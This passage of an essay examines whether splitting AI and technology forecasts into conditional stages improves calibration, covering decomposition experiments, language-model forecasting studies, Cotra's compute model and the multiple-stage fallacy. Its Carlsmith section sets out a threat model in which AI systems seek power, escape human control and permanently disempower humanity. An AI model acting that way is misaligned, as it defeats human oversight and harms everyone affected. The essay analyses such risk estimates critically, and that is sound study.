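| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting helped with five of the six very large numbers in the experiment and hurt with three of the four small ones. It failed on the Argentine question because people disagreed about each part as much as they had about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. Errors compound most when they are in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats this warning and recommends splitting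 mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions.

These results are only mildly encouraging for layered AI forecasts. Splitting helped most when people had no idea how large the answer was, but a forecaster hesitating between 20% and 50% already has a rough idea. The participants also received a list of parts, whereas a forecaster has to choose the parts.

### Splitting a probability

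*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is closer to the point. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions with probabilities, either directly or by way of a related event. If A is the event of interest and B the related one, the indirect answer is:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

The indirect answers were more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate on a quadratic scoring rule, a type of rule that includes the Brier score. But the students were judging facts rather than forecasting, and this formula includes the case in which B doesn't happen. A chain of necessary conditions assumes that the outcome has zero probability in that case, which is wrong whenever there is another way to reach it.

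An experiment on real forecasts was less favourable to splitting. Its 36 participants forecast combinations of events about as well as single events, so splitting would have had little to correct.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can put hundreds of questions to a language model cheaply, so the larger recent tests use models. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast 500 events from late 2025. They then ran it again with three to five subquestions for each event, each with its own research and forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

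The gain came entirely from calibration. The calibration part of the score, where lower is better, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The part that measures how well the model separated likely events from unlikely ones, where higher is better, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that splitting improves calibration, but it is weak. The version with subquestions had more research to draw on, some of it gathered two days later. It beat the plain version in 94.4% of statistical resamples, which is only suggestive. The model also chose its final number after reading the subforecasts, not by multiplying them.

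Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution had announced that it intended to do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved "no".

Asking a model to split a question into parts, without giving it new information, seems to achieve little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Telling the models to break the event into parts raised the Brier score by 0.007, and telling them to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed components) raised it by 0.008. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

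One prompt in their follow-up study clearly worsened forecasts, raising the score by 0.023. The prompt, written by superforecasters, told the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages across all prompts in that study were mostly between 41% and 45%. The prompt did not cover what would follow if the statements were false. Like the people Koehler described, the models may not have fully undone an assumption after making it.

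*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a more disciplined structure, which did better. The forecasting model started with a base probability from a quantitative model, such as one based on a share's past movements. It then listed factors that the base left out and gave each a multiplier on the odds. A base of 40%, for example, is odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A favourable factor of 1.5 and an unfavourable one of 0.8 turn this into 0.67 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, or a probability of 44%. The instructions required the model to merge factors with a common cause, so that it wouldn't count the same evidence twice.

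On questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, this method cut GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 and from 0.103 to 0.087, respectively. Adding the factors also beat using the base probability alone. But the method changed both what the model searched for and how it combined the results. Its factors also push a probability up or down rather than forming a chain of conditions that must all hold.

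Consistency may improve forecasts by itself. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's answers to related questions agree, so that, for example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The method cut the Brier score by about 9% on nearly 1,600 questions. This is a reason to check layered forecasts for contradictions, like those in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, whether or not the layers themselves help.

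### Choosing which conditions to ask about

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied how to find good subquestions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked what earlier events would change their estimates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The measure of a question's value combines both estimates, so an event that would change their minds a great deal but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

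Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This measure relies on each forecaster's prediction of how they would react to the answers, so it doesn't test calibration. The ninefold figure is also rough because it comes from only eight forecasters.

The method does show that people with different views want to split a forecast into different stages. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about extinction mostly named questions about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions, while sceptics mostly named lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that forecasters put their own probabilities into someone else's breakdown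 to see where they differ, but warns that two people may divide up the world too differently for this to work.

Models are bad at predicting which conditions will matter even to their own forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the subquestions on which repeated forecasts would disagree. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events, the predicted subquestions matched the actual points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have. For instance, before forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the airline's cash reserves, but forecasts could also differ over how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered.

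This is a reason to be cautious about fixing the layers before looking at the evidence. It doesn't prove that fixed layers fail, because a condition that every forecast agrees on can still determine the outcome, and people may be better than these models at identifying their own reasoning.

### Feasibility judgements and historical growth

The IPCC's feasibility profiles contain no probabilities to score, but the energy scenarios behind climate policy do contain growth rates, which researchers can compare with the past. Wilson (2010), in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, fitted the same S-shaped curve to historical technologies and to technologies in future scenarios:

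capacity = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here K is the final level, t₀ is the midpoint and b sets the speed. Growth from 10% to 90% of the final level takes ln(81) / b years, or about 29 years if b is 0.15. Wilson found that technologies that grew larger also took longer to grow, in a fairly regular way. In scenarios from MESSAGE, a model the IPCC has used widely, low-carbon technologies grew more slowly than this historical pattern suggests they could. Wilson thought the most likely reason was that the model's settings were too cautious.

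A later study, published in 2021 by Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and colleagues, pointed the other way. The researchers measured the fastest sustained growth of wind and solar power in individual countries. For solar, the typical maximum was an extra 0.6% of the country's electricity supply each year. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C needed solar to add more than 1.4% of the world's electricity supply each year, a pace that looked very demanding.

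The world then did this in 2024, when solar generation grew by about 1.5% of global electricity supply, according to the energy think tank Ember. One year of growth doesn't show that the rate can be sustained, and the 1.5°C scenarios need more than solar panels. Still, a forecaster who had treated the countries' record as an upper limit would have been wrong within three years. Neither study was designed to score feasibility judgements against outcomes, but their disagreement shows how much such judgements depend on which past growth is used as the standard.

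### Cotra's Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" combined technical feasibility with willingness to pay. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In outline, Cotra proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate the computing needed with 2020 methods, using biology as a guide. A human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹. Other anchors fell in between.
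2. Give each anchor a weight, to get a probability distribution for the requirement.
3. Halve the requirement every two to three years, because algorithms improve.
4. Halve the price of computing about every two and a half years.
5. Assume that a company would spend $1 billion on one training run by 2025, and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.
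6. For each year, find the probability that the affordable computing exceeds the requirement.

The answer reached 50% around 2050. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

The economic assumption has held up well. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that training run would have cost about $700 million, not far from Cotra's $1 billion. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress looks much too slow. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months.

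The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move the forecast date by years. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation required is a million times what anyone can afford today. With Cotra's rates for spending, prices and algorithms, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5 a year and closes in about 15 years. If algorithmic progress instead halves the requirement every eight months, the gap shrinks by a factor of 5.3 a year and closes in about eight years. Keeping the layers separate made Cotra's weak assumption easy to find afterwards, but did not prevent it.

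The model's dates aren't forecasts of when AI will be used, because the model leaves out politics and a developer that can afford a training run may still lack the right method.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the estimate into steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

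| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Making versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making attractive versions that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
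| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10% the following year.

By late 2026, the probabilities in the top two rows look too cautious. Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the leading AI company's annual revenue is running at about $65 billion. Raising both rows to 95% and leaving the other four unchanged brings the product to 8.9%. Nothing has happened that settles the other four, but their probabilities may also depend on timing. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have had less time to learn how to control them.

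Carlsmith's steps also don't cleanly separate physical, technical, economic and political conditions. The first step combines technical feasibility with cost, and politics affects several steps, since governments could weaken the incentives to deploy a dangerous system or could stop it before it spread.

### A chain that ends below 1%

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain of steps to argue that transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was less than 1% likely. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor. They also made their probabilities conditional on the earlier steps.

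| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Not done, but models are far more capable than in 2023 |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Unsettled for whole jobs |
| Run it for under $25 per hour of human-level work | 16% | Cheap where models can do the task |
| Invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 60% | Driverless taxis are spreading from a small base |
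| Massively expand chips and power | 46% | Computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | The June restrictions lasted under three weeks |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | None so far |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% | None so far |

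The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Most of the pessimism is technical and economic. Even if the world were certain to avoid war, disease and regulation, the top five rows would limit the chance to 1.1%.

The 16% for running costs lowered the forecast the most, and it now looks like the least reliable estimate. It relied on estimates of how much computing a human brain does. Current models do useful work without anything like a simulated brain, and on the Remote Labor Index the limit of $150 per project is about a quarter of what the professionals charged. The models fail most of those projects because they do them badly. Raising the cost step to 80% multiplies the final probability by five, but only to 2%. Reaching 12% would require raising all five of the top rows to 80% and leaving the rest unchanged.

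Getting through three years without derailment also raises the probability a little. The bottom five rows together give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment over 20 years. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, the chance for the remaining 17 years would be about 44%. But the risk of strict regulation probably rises as AI gets more powerful.

The forecast has not failed, since its deadline is 17 years away. What 2026 has weakened is the case for some of its inputs.

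### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities to get a tiny number. His favourite example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.96.

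Yudkowsky blamed three habits for making these forecasts too low. First, people forget to raise the probabilities of later stages to reflect success in the earlier ones. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the forecaster thought. Second, people avoid extreme probabilities. If ten stages are each 99% likely and a cautious forecaster gives each 90%, the product falls from 90% to 35%. Third, people leave out routes to the outcome that skip a stage.

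Defenders of multiplication can answer some of these objections well. The rule is correct, so a critic should say which number is wrong instead of dismissing the whole chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked their readers to identify the numbers they disagreed with. In laboratory studies of conjunctions, people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, and splitting it might correct this. Silver's failed forecast is only one case, and it was chosen because it failed.

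The result still depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses and which outcome they lead to. Carlsmith acknowledged that using many steps might bias the result downwards. In a review of the report, the AI researcher Nate Soares replied that avoiding catastrophe also requires many things to go right. Someone who split survival into six steps with the same moderate probabilities would conclude that survival was unlikely. Forecasters can check for this bias by building a chain for each outcome and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 1.

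### How dependence changes the product

To see the effect of forgetting to update the later stages, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and an outcome needs two conditions, such as a capable system and a low price.

| | Chance of condition A | Chance of condition B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Slow world | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

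Within each world the conditions are independent. The true chance of both is 0.42, the average of the last column. A forecaster who multiplies the two averages gets only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, because 0.5 is the chance of B before knowing whether A has happened. If A has happened, the world is probably the fast one (0.45 / 0.60 = 75%), so the chance of B is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42.

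Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose condition B is political permission, and rapid progress frightens the public, so that B has a chance of 0.1 in the fast world and 0.9 in the slow one. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is still 0.30, but the true chance of both conditions holding is now (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.18. Technical and economic conditions probably rise and fall together, as in the table. Political conditions might move with technical ones or against them, so always adjusting layered AI forecasts in the same direction would not correct them.

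### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, applying a theory or using personal judgement. Insurers can count past car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and nothing similar enough has happened. Astronomers can model asteroid impacts with physical theory, but no such theory covers technology and politics, and they consider estimates of computing based on the brain far shakier than asteroid models. They describe personal judgement as guesswork presented as a number.

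In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

They also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. This number depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that most of the noise comes from who got the easier ones. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation suggests that about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, and if every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 800 would be enough, which is a lot for rare events but possible to collect.

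Supporters of forecasting reply that a rough estimate can still be useful. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains, confined to the next one to five years, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. This is a good reason to try to improve the estimates, but it doesn't show that present ones are good. A government also has to act on some view of the risk, as it does with flood defences, whether or not it writes down a number.

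The objection is weaker for layered forecasts in general than for forecasts of extinction. A step such as "firms will pay for this by 2028" has precedents and a deadline, as do many technical and political steps. Splitting a forecast of an unprecedented outcome into stages separates the steps that have evidence from those that have none. The danger is that the well-supported steps make the combined probability look better supported than it is. In Carlsmith's chain, a well-supported 95% for the incentives would not support the 40% for a total loss of human control.

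### A test that could settle it

An experiment testing whether splitting a forecast into stages improves calibration would need questions about actual use, such as whether driverless taxis will provide a certain share of rides in a named city by a certain date. The organisers should draw these questions at random from a large pool covering AI, medicine, energy and transport, with deadlines one to three years away. They would then randomly assign forecasters to four groups and give each group the same background reading and amount of time.

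| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Direct | Give one probability |
| Product | Give a conditional probability for each layer, and one for actual use if all the conditions hold; the organisers multiply them |
| Layers, then judgement | Do the same, then choose a final probability freely |
| Own list | Write down the same number of considerations of any kind, then give one probability |

The "own list" group matters most because Bosse and colleagues' gain might have come from extra research, and any task that makes people think longer could have a similar effect. A gain can be attributed to layering only if the layered groups beat this one. If the third group beats the second, the layers help people think but the multiplication makes their forecasts worse.

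The experiment has to be large. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, the change in Brier score from telling a model to split up an event had a standard deviation of 0.128 across forecasts. With that much variation, an experiment with one forecast per question would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01, or about 320 to detect an improvement of 0.02. Averaging several forecasters on each question would reduce these numbers. Language models could make many of the forecasts cheaply, but people would have to do at least part of the test because they may not respond to stages in the same way as models.

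Judges who don't know the forecasts should also record whether each condition held, as far as anyone can tell. The organisers could then score the technical, economic and political estimates separately, and see whether forecasters err most on one layer or on how the layers depend on each other. They should publish the analysis plan before the first question closes, and ask some questions again with a ten-year deadline. Those could be scored only in the late 2030s, but AI forecasts usually look about that far ahead.
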